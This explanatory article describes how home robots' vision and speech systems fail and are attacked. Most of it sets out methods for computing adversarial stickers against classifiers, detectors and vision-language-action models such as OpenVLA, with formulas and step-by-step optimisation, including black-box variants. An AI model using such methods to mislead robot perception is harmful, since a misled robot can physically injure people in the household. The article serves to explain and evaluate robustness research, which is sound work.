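# Adversarial stickers, household noise and accents: how home robots are made to mis-see and mishear

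## How does a home robot see and hear, and what counts as an attack on it?

A home robot is a machine that does physical work in a household, such as vacuuming a floor or fetching a cup, with some independence from its owner. It relies on sensors, mainly cameras and microphones, and on software that uses their signals to estimate what is in the room and what somebody has just said. A printed pattern or a written word in front of the camera can make the software report the wrong object, and a running tap, an unfamiliar accent or a specially designed sound can make it transcribe the wrong words. A robot may physically act on such an error, for example by carrying the wrong thing to somebody's mouth, whereas a phone assistant would give a wrong answer.

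Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 500 papers on AI systems that act in the physical world. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, they treat perception as the innermost layer of these systems because a mislabelled object leads to faulty reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous action.

### From a request to a movement

When somebody says "bring me the cup", a home robot usually goes through seven stages to turn the sound into movement, and an error can occur at any of them.

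| Stage | What it produces | An error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word | A signal to start listening | The detector misses the word, or responds to a similar sound from a television |
| Speech recognition | The text "bring me the cup" | "Cup" becomes "cap" |
| Interpretation | An action, an object and a destination | A remark to another person becomes an order |
| Camera image | A grid of coloured pixels | Glare or darkness hides the cup |
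| Object recognition | A label and a position for each object | A bottle of cleaner gets the label "cup" |
| Plan | A sequence: drive, reach, grasp, return | The route runs through an obstacle that has no label |
| Movement | Commands to the motors | The gripper closes beside the handle |

Later stages do not correct errors from earlier ones unless a designer has built in a check. If the robot's speech recognition mishears a request as "bring me the cap", the robot will look for a cap, even if every later stage works correctly.

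In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich (2026) built such a chain for a robotic arm on a wheelchair. The user says "Hey Rudi", and a small detector running on a laptop picks up the phrase. Sound leaves the device only after this, when it is sent to a large language model that accepts audio directly and so needs no separate transcription stage. For the request "bring the cup up so I can drink", the model fills in a form with the cup as target and the user's mouth as destination. A separate program then uses fixed rules to check that the request matches a supported function, that target and destination are present and unambiguous, that a trained and authorised routine exists, that the arm is ready and the target visible, and that speed and reach stay within limits. If every check passes, a vision-language-action model (explained below) receives a fixed instruction and the images from two cameras,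 and moves the arm. The word "stop" skips these steps and goes straight from the local detector to the arm's controller.

The prototype handled 55 of 60 spoken commands correctly and completed 16 of 20 deliveries. It halted on all 20 stop commands, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds. The samples are small, and the first author spoke all 60 commands. Sixteen successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate between roughly 58% and 92%, and a stop function that failed one time in ten would still halt on all 20 commands about 12% of the time. Most of the failed deliveries were missed grasps, and success varied with the lighting and background even without an attack.

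The rules in *VoiceGuard* are good at catching gaps in a request but less suited to catching plausible mistakes. If the user said "cup" and the language model returned "bottle", the request would pass every check as long as a bottle was in view and the robot had a trained routine for it.

Other builders divide the work differently. The robot in *Development of a Humanoid Robot Prototype for Multimodal Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) first transcribes speech, then uses a model to reduce "Take a cup and put it on the plate" to an action, an object and a location. A detector finds objects in the colour image, a stereo camera supplies their depth, and software uses the resulting coordinates to calculate how the arm must bend. Designers also differ over how to mark the start and end of a command. In *Homebot* (2026), a home assistant, full speech recognition starts only after a wake-word match.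 The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) acts on an instruction only after the speaker ends it with "execute"; an earlier version waited for three seconds of silence instead. Such words reduce the chance that the robot will act on stray conversation, but anyone with a loudspeaker can play them too.

### Three designs for vision

The oldest design still in use is a detector with fixed categories. The humanoid prototype above uses one from the YOLO ("you only look once") family. For each image, the detector returns a set of boxes, each with a category from a list its developers chose before training. An object that is not on the list gets the wrong category or no box. An attacker therefore has two obvious aims, to make a box disappear or to change its category.

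A vision-language model has no such list. In the matching kind, of which CLIP is the best-known example, one network turns an image *x* into a vector *f(x)* and another turns a phrase *t* into a vector *g(t)*. Training on pictures with captions pushes the vectors of matching pairs to point the same way. To decide what an image shows, the software computes for each candidate phrase

similarity(*x*, *t*) = *f(x)* · *g(t)* / (‖*f(x)*‖ ‖*g(t)*‖)

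and picks the phrase with the highest value. The owner can thus ask for "the chipped blue mug" although nobody ever made a category for it. Other vision-language models take an image and a question and write out an answer. In either case an attacker tries to move the image closer to the wrong words.

A vision-language-action model also produces the commands that move the robot. To build one, developers take a trained vision-language model and add an output stage that predicts robot actions (1X, 2026). *Redwood AI* (2025) describes the small model of this type, with 160 million parameters, that 1X uses in its humanoid robot NEO. About five times a second, it combines the instruction, the camera image and the positions and forces of the joints, and produces commands for the arms, hands and walking. Such a model need not produce a label or a box first, so a separate program may have nothing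 to check until the robot moves. But NEO's model gets a new image about every fifth of a second, so it may recover from a brief misreading.

1X has also tried a design outside these three. A much larger model, with 14 billion parameters, takes a written prompt and one camera frame and generates a video of NEO doing the task. A second model works out the movements that would produce the video, and the robot executes them. Five seconds of video take 11 seconds to compute. When 1X prompted the model with "pull tissue", some of the videos showed NEO picking up the whole box. The robot succeeded at that task in 30% of attempts, and in 45% when it executed the best of eight videos. 1X lists replanning during longer tasks as future work, so an error in the starting frame could affect several seconds of movement.

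### Home robots on sale in 2026

Makers publish object counts and product names more readily than the design of their models. Roborock says its *Saros 10R*, a robot vacuum with a colour camera and 3D sensors, recognises 108 types of object, and its successor, the *Saros 20*, more than 300. These counts suggest a detector with fixed categories, but Roborock does not name the kind of model. Both machines respond to "Hello Rocky" without a network connection. On the 10R, this built-in assistant handles only a few commands, so a misheard word can do limited harm: starting and pausing, choosing a room or a cleaning mode, emptying the dust, and washing the mops. Both machines also take commands through Amazon's, Apple's and Google's voice services, which adds a second speech system with its own errors.

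The newer machine's longer list of objects has not made it more dependable. In *Roborock Saros 10R vs Saros 20*, the review site RTINGS found that the 10R consistently avoided pet waste, but the Saros 20 could not be trusted to do so.

Among robots with arms, NEO is the best documented. 1X's *NEO* order page lists a $200 deposit and says US deliveries start in 2026; The Robot Report puts the price at $20,000, or $499 a month. The robot has two wide-angle cameras and four microphones that together can favour sound from one direction. The order page calls NEO's model, Redwood, a "vision language model", but the technical description is of a vision-language-action model. Redwood receives spoken requests indirectly. A language model running outside the robot extracts the goal from the conversation, and another program turns that goal into a vector, which Redwood receives as its instruction, so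 an error in the conversation can still reach Redwood as a well-formed instruction.

According to the Czech outlet SMARTmania, in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the first owners will get a robot that does only basic tasks on its own, and a 1X employee wearing a VR headset will steer it through the rest by appointment. A sticker computed to fool Redwood might not fool that employee.

Weave's $7,999 Isaac 1 also relies partly on remote operators. The Next Web reported in *Weave’s $7,999 Isaac 1 bets home robots don’t need legs or fingers* that deliveries would start in September, only in California. According to *Weave Robotics*, the company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, Isaac acts on a voice or text command or on a routine set in an app. In January, SwitchBot announced its onero H1 with its own vision-language-action model, OmniSense (Android Authority, *SwitchBot just made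 a robot butler*, 2026). The H1 belongs on this list only provisionally because this was an announcement, not a delivery to homes.

### Attacks and ordinary failures

An attack is an input that someone has chosen in order to make the system err. It is an ordinary failure when a barking dog drowns out a command or a speech recogniser cannot understand a Glaswegian accent. The difference is intention, and the robot may move in exactly the same way in both cases.

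Ordinary failures matter because they happen without an attacker. *VoiceGuard* mishandled 5 of its 60 test commands, and at that rate a person who gave 20 commands a day would meet one or two errors daily. Most would be harmless, but an attacker can try input after input until one produces the wrong movement, then use it at a bad moment. A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence of safety against attack, and a robot that resists every known attack may still fail someone whose accent its developers never tested. Some problems fit neither category well. Xiao and Cossovich point out that a caregiver's speech reaches the wheelchair's microphone as easily as the user's, and a robot can transcribe every word correctly and still obey the wrong person.

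Researchers define an attack using a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which change to the input will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without that access, for instance by submitting inputs and observing the results. An attack transfers when it is computed on one model and succeeds against another. Transfer matters a great deal for household products because a stranger is unlikely to have the robot's own software but can download a similar public model and develop the attack on that. Li and colleagues note that many systems share the same image encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, and inherit their weaknesses. If a closed product contains a public encoder, an attacker can study that part of it directly.

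Their survey also suggests how far the research is from conditions in a home. It tabulates 29 attacks on visual perception, of which 20 are white-box. Fifteen are digital, meaning that the researchers altered the image data and put nothing in front of a camera. One of these, from 2017, targeted the vision software of iCub, a humanoid research robot, but many of the others concern road traffic. The other 14 attacks are labelled "physical", but that may not mean they were tested in the real world, since the survey lists only a driving simulator or a game engine as the data source for four of them.

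The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate:

attack success rate = trials in which the attack had its intended effect / all trials

An attack's success rate depends on the intended effect, since making a robot miss a cup is much easier than making it pick up a knife. The rate also needs to be compared with the failure rate when there is no attack. The *VoiceGuard* arm failed 4 of 20 deliveries without an attack. If it failed 5 of 20 with a sticker on the tray, counting all five failures as successful attacks would give a success rate of 25%, even though the arm failed 20% of deliveries without the sticker.

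### Signal-to-noise ratio and word error rate

Two further measures describe what happens to speech. Signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with the power of all other sound at the microphone, in decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 log₁₀ (speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, speech and noise have equal power. At 10 decibels the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and below zero the noise is stronger. Roborock rates the Saros 10R at 55 decibels in its quiet mopping mode. If speech arrives at 60 decibels, a normal level for conversation at a metre, the ratio is 5 decibels and the speech has about three times the power of the noise. If the speaker steps back to two metres, the speech loses about 6 decibels in open space and the ratio falls to −1. The true ratio is probably lower, because the microphone is on the robot, close to its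 motors.

Word error rate measures the damage in the transcript. It counts the words that the recogniser substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) or inserted (*I*), and divides by the number of words actually spoken (*N*):

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

For a robot, the share of commands carried out correctly is a more informative measure than word error rate, though many speech studies report only word error rate. If a recogniser hears "turn off the oven" as "turn on the oven", one word in four is wrong, which is a word error rate of 25%, and the mistake reverses the command. Dropping "the" would also give a rate of 25%, but the oven would still be turned off as intended. Hearing "Please turn off the oven now" as "turn off the oven" gives a higher rate, 33%, and does no harm.

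Some systems deliberately tolerate small errors. The puzzle-assembling robot arm in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) compares Korean speech with a short list of commands and accepts a near-match up to an edit distance of 2. Edit distance is usually the number of single letters one must replace, add or remove to turn one text into another. The arm's commands for start, stop and retry are quite different words, so the tolerance may do little harm there. In English, "on" becomes "off" in two edits, so a system with the same tolerance and only "turn on the oven" on its list could accept "turn off the oven".

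## How can a printed sticker make a vision system see the wrong thing?

A classifier, the simplest kind of vision model, gives one label to a whole image. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, scores each of 1,000 labels, including "banana" and "toaster", and reports the highest-scoring one.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to change a vision model's output when it is in view. Most patches are easy to notice. A person sees both the garish sticker on the table and the banana beside it, but the model may output only "toaster".

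### Computing the pattern

Developers train a model by gradient. For each internal parameter, a program calculates whether a small increase would bring the output closer to the correct label, and then adjusts the parameter slightly in the better direction. An attacker with a copy of the finished model can leave the parameters alone and apply the same calculation to the pixels of a sticker:

1. Paste a square of arbitrary pixels into a training photograph.
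2. Run the model and read off the score of the wrong label that the attacker wants, such as "toaster".
3. Calculate, for each pixel of the square, how the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker.
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, keep its colour within the range an image can hold, and start again.

The pasting step has a simple formula:

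*x′* = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *p*

Here *x* is the original photograph, *p* is the patch on a canvas of the same size, and *x′* is the result. The mask *m* is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term blanks out the part of the photograph that the patch will cover, and the second puts the patch there.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, used this method against the Inception v3 classifier, with a square patch that covered about 2% of the image and stayed off the main object. At each step they raised the score of the label they wanted and lowered the score of whichever label ranked highest. They first fitted each patch to one photograph and one position. When they moved such a patch by a single pixel, the classifier returned to the original label with high confidence.

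They then picked a random photograph and a random position at every step, so that no patch would depend on one background. They made 14 patches, each for a different label, and pasted them into the corner of 100 new photographs. When they limited the patches to the colours of a normal image, the classifier ranked the wanted label first in 74% of cases. The "baseball" patch scored highly on almost every kind of photograph, but the "volcano" patch did so on very few. This is perhaps because a classifier can recognise a baseball from a small area of texture but needs the overall shape of a volcano. All these tests used image files, with no printer or camera.

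### Expectation over transformation

A sticker in a room has to work even though the printer has altered its colours, and it has to keep working as the camera approaches and tilts and the lighting changes. By 2017, researchers had fooled a classifier with printed images photographed almost straight on, but others found that the effect often disappeared after a small change of viewpoint.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018, first circulated in 2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues proposed including these disturbances in the calculation. At every step, the program applies random angles, distances and lighting conditions to the pattern, then adjusts the pixels according to the average result. They named the method expectation over transformation, where "expectation" is the mathematical term for an average over random draws.

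To illustrate the effect of the averaging with invented numbers, suppose a classifier gives "banana", the true class, a score of 4 in each of three camera poses. An attacker wants "toaster" to score higher.

| | Pose 1 | Pose 2 | Pose 3 | Average | Poses won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| "Toaster", patch tuned to pose 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 | 1 |
| "Toaster", patch tuned to the average | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

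The patch tuned to the average scores two points lower in the first pose, but its margin there was large enough that it still fools the system. Its score rises enough in the second pose to fool the system there too, but it still fails in the third.

Athalye and colleagues applied the method to whole objects. They took a computer model of a turtle, computed a surface colouring that would make Inception v3 classify the turtle as a rifle from any side, and 3D-printed the turtle in colour. They chose "rifle" at random. The calculation also penalised visible changes to the original colouring, so the object still looked like a turtle. They included random colour errors among the transformations because the printer reproduced colours inaccurately.

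A printed turtle designed to pass for a rifle was photographed 100 times from different positions around it. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, some other wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. A printed baseball designed to pass for an espresso was labelled an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and a baseball in 10. The classifier had labelled unmodified prints of both objects correctly every time, so the printing itself did not cause the errors.

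Covering a wider range of transformations generally requires a more conspicuous change to the object, and the method gives no guarantee outside the range the attacker has chosen. The range chosen for the turtle included every rotation but only a narrow band of camera distances, and a robot driving across a room will see it from many more distances.

### The toaster sticker

The turtle was a specially made object. In December 2017, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used the same averaging to make something more portable, a flat sticker that anybody could print and put beside any object. They looked for the patch that solves

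*p̂* = arg max over *p* of E [ log Pr(*ŷ* | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*)) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *p* is a candidate patch, and *p̂* is the one the calculation settles on.
- *x* is a photograph drawn at random from a training set.
- *l* is a random position in the photograph.
- *t* is a random transformation of the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size.
- *A* is the pasting operation: transform *p* by *t*, then put it on *x* at *l*.
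- *ŷ* is the label the attacker wants, and Pr is the probability that the model assigns to it.
- E is the average over all the random draws, and "arg max" means the patch for which this average is highest.

Because of the logarithm, a patch gains little from raising its score in a pose it already wins. Suppose "banana" and "toaster" are the only labels in the invented example, and the first patch's score in pose 1 rises from 9 to 20. Its average score would rise from 3.3 to 7, above the 5 of the patch tuned to the average, although it would still win only one pose. Its average log probability would stay at about −2.36, well below the other patch's −0.56.

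In the best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the classifier VGG16 classified the image as a banana with 97% confidence. When they put the printed sticker on the table, VGG16 classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack, because VGG16 was one of the five models they used to compute the sticker. The two percentages are the model's confidence on a pair of photographs, not a success rate.

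In their systematic tests, which were digital, they pasted patches of various sizes at random positions into photographs, using 400 photographs for each size. The computed patches did far better than the control, a picture of an ordinary toaster. Karmon and colleagues, summarising these results, report that a patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases on a model the attacker has, and about 35% if it is disguised as an innocent design.

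A sticker's area in the image falls with the square of its distance from the camera, so one that fills 10% of the view at half a metre fills 2.5% at one metre and about 0.6% at two. If a sticker has to fill a large share of the view to work, whoever places it has to predict where the robot will be.

Brown and colleagues also tried the printed sticker on a phone app whose model they had not used to make it, and it worked only when it took up much of the picture. They recommended keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright. They had not adjusted the colours for printing, which they thought might partly explain the weak result.

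Many later attackers adjust their patches for printing. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) use a method adapted from earlier work that adds two penalties to the objective. One is the average squared difference between each pixel and the nearest colour a printer can produce. The other is the average difference between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth areas over fine speckle. Liang and colleagues gave both penalties small weights and applied all their patches digitally, so their results do not show how much the penalties help when a patch is printed.

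### Why a small pattern can outweigh the rest of a scene

Brown and colleagues attributed the sticker's effect to the fact that a classifier must give one answer even when a photograph contains several things, such as a banana, a notebook and a table. Training therefore teaches it to pick out the most prominent item. A computed patch can be more densely packed with features that raise the "toaster" score than any real toaster is. This explanation fits the fact that the toaster picture performed poorly. It also fits the patches made by Karmon and colleagues, many of which contain recognisable fur or eyes from the target class.

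A sticker can dominate a vision model's output because of how the model combines evidence. Many classifiers are convolutional networks, which calculate evidence for each label in many overlapping regions of the image and then average it. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) identifies two weaknesses in this design, the first of which is that the regions are very large. In the widely used ResNet-50, each region covers 483 by 483 pixels, more than a standard input image of 224 by 224. A patch almost anywhere can therefore influence most of the regions, though its influence is strongest near a region's centre.

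The second weakness is the averaging, which lets a few extreme values outweigh many moderate ones. In an example with ten regions, again with invented numbers, "banana" scores 5 points higher than "toaster" in eight regions, and "toaster" scores 30 points higher in the two near the patch. A majority vote would give "banana" eight to two, but the average puts "toaster" ahead by 2 points, since (2 × 30 − 8 × 5) / 10 = 2.

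Xiang and colleagues tested a patch covering 3% of the pixels on 5,000 photographs. The share of image regions that pointed to a wrong label rose from 60% to 84%, but the final label was wrong for 99.9% of the photographs. The patch had produced unusually large values for the attacker's label, which raised its average across the regions enough to decide the final label.

Transformers, which many newer vision models use, combine information by a different route. A transformer cuts the image into tiles and calculates from each tile a query vector *q*, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. Each tile then collects values from all the others, in proportion to how well its own query matches their keys:

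weight of tile *j* for tile *i* = exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*) / sum of exp(*qᵢ* · *kₙ* / √*d*) over all tiles *n*

where *d* is the length of the vectors. Because of the exponential function, a moderate lead in the match becomes an overwhelming lead in weight. If an image has 196 tiles and one key matches a query by 10 more than every other key does, that one tile receives about 99% of the weight.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, computed patches that exploit this by moving the key of the patch's tile towards the queries of all the other tiles. Information from the patch then displaces information from the rest of the scene. Patches covering 0.5% of the image reduced the accuracy of one transformer classifier to 0%. These were white-box attacks with the patch at a position fixed in advance, so they show how sensitive the models are under the best conditions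 for an attacker, which would be rare for a sticker.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested patches that were more like stickers, with random rotations, sizes, lighting and simulated creases. Four transformers classified pictures by whether they showed a person. The attack success rate ranged from 40% to 99.97%, and was 65% for DINOv3, the newest of the four. But the patches measured 30% to 60% of the image size, so some of the errors may have come from covering up the person.

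Karmon and colleagues disputed the idea that a patch fools a model by being prominent. They calculated which pixels would have to change to restore the correct label, and the area needing the most change overlapped the patch in fewer than 6% of cases. In one picture of a sports car that the model labelled an iPod, the changes strengthened the car and barely altered the patch. They concluded that the network often fails to identify the patch as the source of the error.

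Their calculation is too narrow to settle the dispute, because a gradient measures only the effect of a small change. If a patch has pushed the score for its label far above the others, small changes to the patch may make little difference, even though removing it would restore the correct label. Brown and colleagues' banana was labelled correctly until they added the sticker, so the sticker caused the change. But the result is a problem for defences that use gradients to find the patch.

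A patch's size and position both affect how often it fools a classifier. For *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted ready-made patches into ImageNet photographs and tested four standard classifiers. Patches covering 5% of the image produced a wrong label in 37% to 57% of cases when placed at random, and in 43% to 63% when a program placed them over the main object. Patches with a quarter of that area, placed at random, produced a wrong label in 19% to 35% of cases. Any wrong label counted as a success, so these figures again include errors caused by hiding part of the object.

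### Why detectors are a different target

A classifier chooses one label for the whole image, so a patch that raises the score for "toaster" high enough replaces "banana" in the output. A detector can label several objects in the same image. The YOLO detectors described earlier divide the image into a grid, and each cell proposes several boxes, each with a confidence score and a set of label probabilities. A toaster patch on the table may therefore get its own box, labelled "toaster", while the banana keeps its box, as Brown and colleagues expected in 2017.

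An attacker therefore has to choose a different objective. An early method called DPatch trained the patch to make the detector report it as the only object. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, explained that this works poorly because the training objective is nearly met once the detector has found the patch, and suppressing the other boxes adds little. The original DPatch's pixel values could also fall outside the range of real colours, and a patch with such values could not be printed.

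Lee and Kolter used the correct answer instead, and tried to make the detector's output as bad as possible by that standard:

*δ̂* = arg max over *δ* of E [ *J*(*h*(*A*(*δ*, *x*, *t*)), *y*) ]

The patch is now *δ*, and *A* again pastes it into photograph *x* after a random transformation *t*, which here includes the position. The detector *h* returns its boxes, *y* is the list of true boxes and labels, and *J* is the loss, a number that grows as the two lists diverge. Every real object in the photograph contributes to *J*, so the calculation gains by making the detector miss each of them. At each step the patch changes by

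*δ* ← clip( *δ* + *α* · sign(∇*J*) )

∇*J* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each component of the gradient is positive or negative. *α* is the step size, and "clip" brings colour values outside the permitted range back into it.

In tests on YOLOv3, the patch was placed at random positions and covered between 4% and 8% of the image. Detection was measured by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when it draws false boxes. At the confidence threshold normally used for live video, the patch cut the score from 40.9 to 7.2, while DPatch, restricted to real colours, reduced it only to 26.8. Because false boxes also lower the score, the fall to 7.2 does not mean that the detector missed four objects in five. People remained the easiest category to detect, with a score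 of 23.

The patch did not have to cover the objects it hid. Researchers call this a remote patch, and *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling* (2024) notes that it is harder to make than one placed on its target. An ordinary patch would have to be stuck to a cup to hide it, but a remote patch might work as a picture on the wall behind the cup, and it could hide several objects at once. A robot with depth sensors would still detect that something was there, so it might avoid the cup even if it could not find it when asked.

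Lee and Kolter printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam connected to YOLOv3. The patch kept the detector from recognizing nearby objects, including moving ones, but it had less effect on distant objects and failed against some that the detector had found with high confidence. They documented this with pictures and a video but gave no success rate. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh later tested the same patch indoors and reported in *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) that it no longer affected the detection of a tennis racket about 400 pixels away.

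The same approach extends to models that accept free text, with a change in the score that the attacker lowers. Liang and colleagues set out the three versions side by side:

| Kind of model | What the attacker pushes down |
|---|---|
| Detector with fixed categories | The highest confidence that any proposed box gives to the object |
| Detector that accepts any phrase | The highest similarity between any region of the image and the phrase |
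| Vision-language model that writes out a box | The probability that the model begins to write a box for the object when asked |

In one set of digital tests of patches that hide people, vision-language models were not reliably safer than detectors. The patches' success depended more on the individual model than on its type, ranging from 9% to 78% across eleven models. The tests included only pictures in which the model could still find the person behind a plain grey square of the same size, which excluded errors caused merely by covering part of the person. This control would have made Kimhi's and Cools's tests easier to interpret.

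All these calculations need the model's gradients, but an attacker can estimate a gradient without access to the model's internals. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a program that makes small changes to a patch, measures how the detector's scores change, and keeps the direction that helps. It also searches for a good position and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. One printed result changed a detector's top answer from a bicycle, at a confidence of 0.95, to a motorbike, at 0.36. The program needs the scores after every trial, but an outsider can usually see only how a finished home robot moves.

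## What does a sticker do to a robot whose model turns images directly into movement?

An attacker tries to change the label that a detector or classifier outputs. A vision-language-action model outputs a movement instead, so the attacker needs a pattern that alters the movement enough to make the robot fail at its task. For example, a robot reaching for a cup might knock it over or miss it.

Most researchers test such patterns on OpenVLA, a public vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, and in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The tasks come in four groups of ten. A typical "Spatial" task is to pick up the bowl between a plate and a small dish. "Object" tasks involve picking out a particular product, "Goal" tasks include opening a drawer, and "Long" tasks have several stages. The arm must finish each task within a limit of 220 to 520 steps, depending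 on the group, so it can fail by taking too long even if it breaks nothing.

### From a wrong label to a wrong movement

At every step OpenVLA returns seven numbers:

*A* = (Δ*x*, Δ*y*, Δ*z*, Δ*r*ₓ, Δ*r*ᵧ, Δ*r*_z, gripper)

Of the model's seven output numbers, the first three shift the robot's hand, the next three turn it, and the last opens or closes the gripper. The model picks each shift and turn from 256 evenly spaced values, much as a classifier picks a label. An attacker could therefore reuse the method for classifiers and push the model away from the correct label. But neighbouring labels stand for almost the same movement, about 0.007 apart on the model's scale. Moving the output by one label would be enough to fool a classifier, but the robot's arm would still pick up the cup.

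Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, therefore measured how far the movement was from the correct one. They computed patches with full access to OpenVLA and tried three objectives:

- **Large error.** For each number, the program finds the end of the permitted range that lies farthest from the correct value and pulls the output towards it. If the range runs from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.3, the program aims for −1. A gradient cannot follow a jump from one label to another, so the program works with the average of all 256 values, weighted by the model's probabilities.
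- **Wrong direction.** The program considers only the three numbers that shift the hand. With *v* as the correct shift and *v′* as the shift under attack, it minimises α · cos(*v′*, *v*) + β / ‖*v′* − *v*‖. The first term falls as the hand turns away from its proper path, and the second falls as the two shifts grow further apart.
- **Chosen movement.** The program raises the probability of a value that the attacker has picked in advance.

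They also proposed scoring the damage as the actual deviation divided by the largest possible one. If the model returned −0.35 in the example above, the deviation would be 0.65 out of a possible 1.3, or 50%.

Wang and colleagues reported that failures rose by up to 100% in simulation. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared patches built for these objectives with one designed only to cause a wrong label and one made of random noise. The table shows the share of LIBERO tasks that OpenVLA completed.

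| Patch | Computed on simulated scenes | Computed on footage of real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Random noise | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Wrong label | 0.5% | 21.2% |
| Large error | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrong direction | 10.3% | 29.3% |
| Chosen movement | 6.9% | 30.3% |

Lu and colleagues scored both columns in simulation, although they call the second "physical". The columns differ in which version of OpenVLA they used to compute the patch.

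With a patch from simulated scenes, the wrong-label objective worked about as well as the large-error one and better than the wrong-direction one. In principle, a wrong label can be a neighbouring one with a similar value, but this hardly hindered an attacker with full access. This is probably because the calculation keeps lowering the probability of the correct label even after the model picks a wrong one, which may also make similar values less likely. The large-error objective had a clear advantage only when the patch came from a model trained on different scenes.

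### How errors build up

A classifier starts afresh with every photograph. A robot's next photograph depends on what it has just done:

*aₜ* = *f*(*xₜ* ⊕ *p*, *l*)  and  *sₜ₊₁* = *T*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)

The model receives an instruction and an image with the sticker in it, and returns a movement. The movement changes the state of the arm and the table, and the camera then photographs the new state.

A simplified model shows how much depends on the robot's ability to correct itself. Suppose the patch adds an error *b* at every step, and a fraction *c* of the earlier error survives:

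*eₜ₊₁* = *c* · *eₜ* + *b*

With *b* = 1 millimetre and *c* = 0.5, the error settles at 2 millimetres and may do no harm. If the robot corrects nothing, *c* is 1 and the hand is 10 centimetres off after 100 steps. The value of *c* can also exceed 1, because a displaced hand gives the camera a view unlike anything in the training data, and the model then makes further mistakes. At *c* = 1.05, the formula gives an error of 2.6 metres after 100 steps, so the arm would reach the end of its range before then.

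*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated runs in which the arm recovered from deviations and others in which the deviations accumulated. The paper's own patch usually changed the direction of movement by 30 to 60 degrees in the first frame where it appeared. With an older patch that sent the arm in the wrong direction, the arm often recovered after a brief detour. The "Spatial" tasks were harder to disrupt because their short, constrained movements let the arm correct small deviations. In the "Long" tasks, the deviations accumulated and the arm often ran out of time.

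1X's NEO receives new images frequently, which may let it recover from a brief misreading. This helps less against a sticker that stays in view, because each new image also contains the sticker.

### Other targets inside the model

The objectives above need gradients from the whole model, including its final output. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) work further upstream, on the encoder that turns an image into vectors. Their attack is called EDPA, short for Embedding Disruption Patch Attack. The encoder cuts the image into tiles and gives each tile *i* a vector *pᵢ*, and a text encoder gives each word *j* of the instruction a vector *wⱼ*. One part of the objective pushes the tile vectors away from their values without the patch. The other changes how well the tiles match the words:

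average over all *i* and *j* of | cos(*pᵢ*, *wⱼ*) − cos(*p′ᵢ*, *wⱼ*) |

where *p′ᵢ* is the tile's vector with the patch in the image. If the tiles that show the cup no longer match the word "cup", the rest of the model has little to go on.

EDPA needs no information about the robot arm or about the language model that produces the movement. "Model-agnostic" is a generous description all the same, as the attacker still needs the encoder's parameters. Many robots use public encoders, but a developer may have retrained the encoder along with the rest of the model, and the public copy would then be a less exact guide. In LIBERO simulations the patches substantially increased failures in several models, and OpenVLA resisted them least. (Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder as a defence.)

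UPA-RFAS, the attack by Lu and colleagues, is designed for someone who has access to one model and wants to disrupt another. It also disturbs image vectors, an effect that should carry over if different models represent a scene in similar ways. While computing the patch, the program adds faint noise to each image to counteract the patch's effect, so that only a pattern that withstands such changes succeeds. Of two more terms in the objective, one draws the model's attention from the words of the instruction to the patch, and the other gives the patch a vector close to those of phrases such as "pick up" or "left" and far from that of the actual instruction.

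In the 2026 study, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues limit what the attacker can see in advance. Earlier methods calculated the patch from frames of a complete run, which an attacker would rarely have. Theirs uses only the first 10 to 40 frames, and the patch must work for the rest of the run. The program places the patch where the model's attention is strongest and computes its pattern. The pattern shifts the attention linked to the nouns in the instruction, so that the model matches "bowl" to the wrong part of the table, and it steers the hand towards the sharpest available bend in its path. The attacker still needs the model's attention values and gradients.

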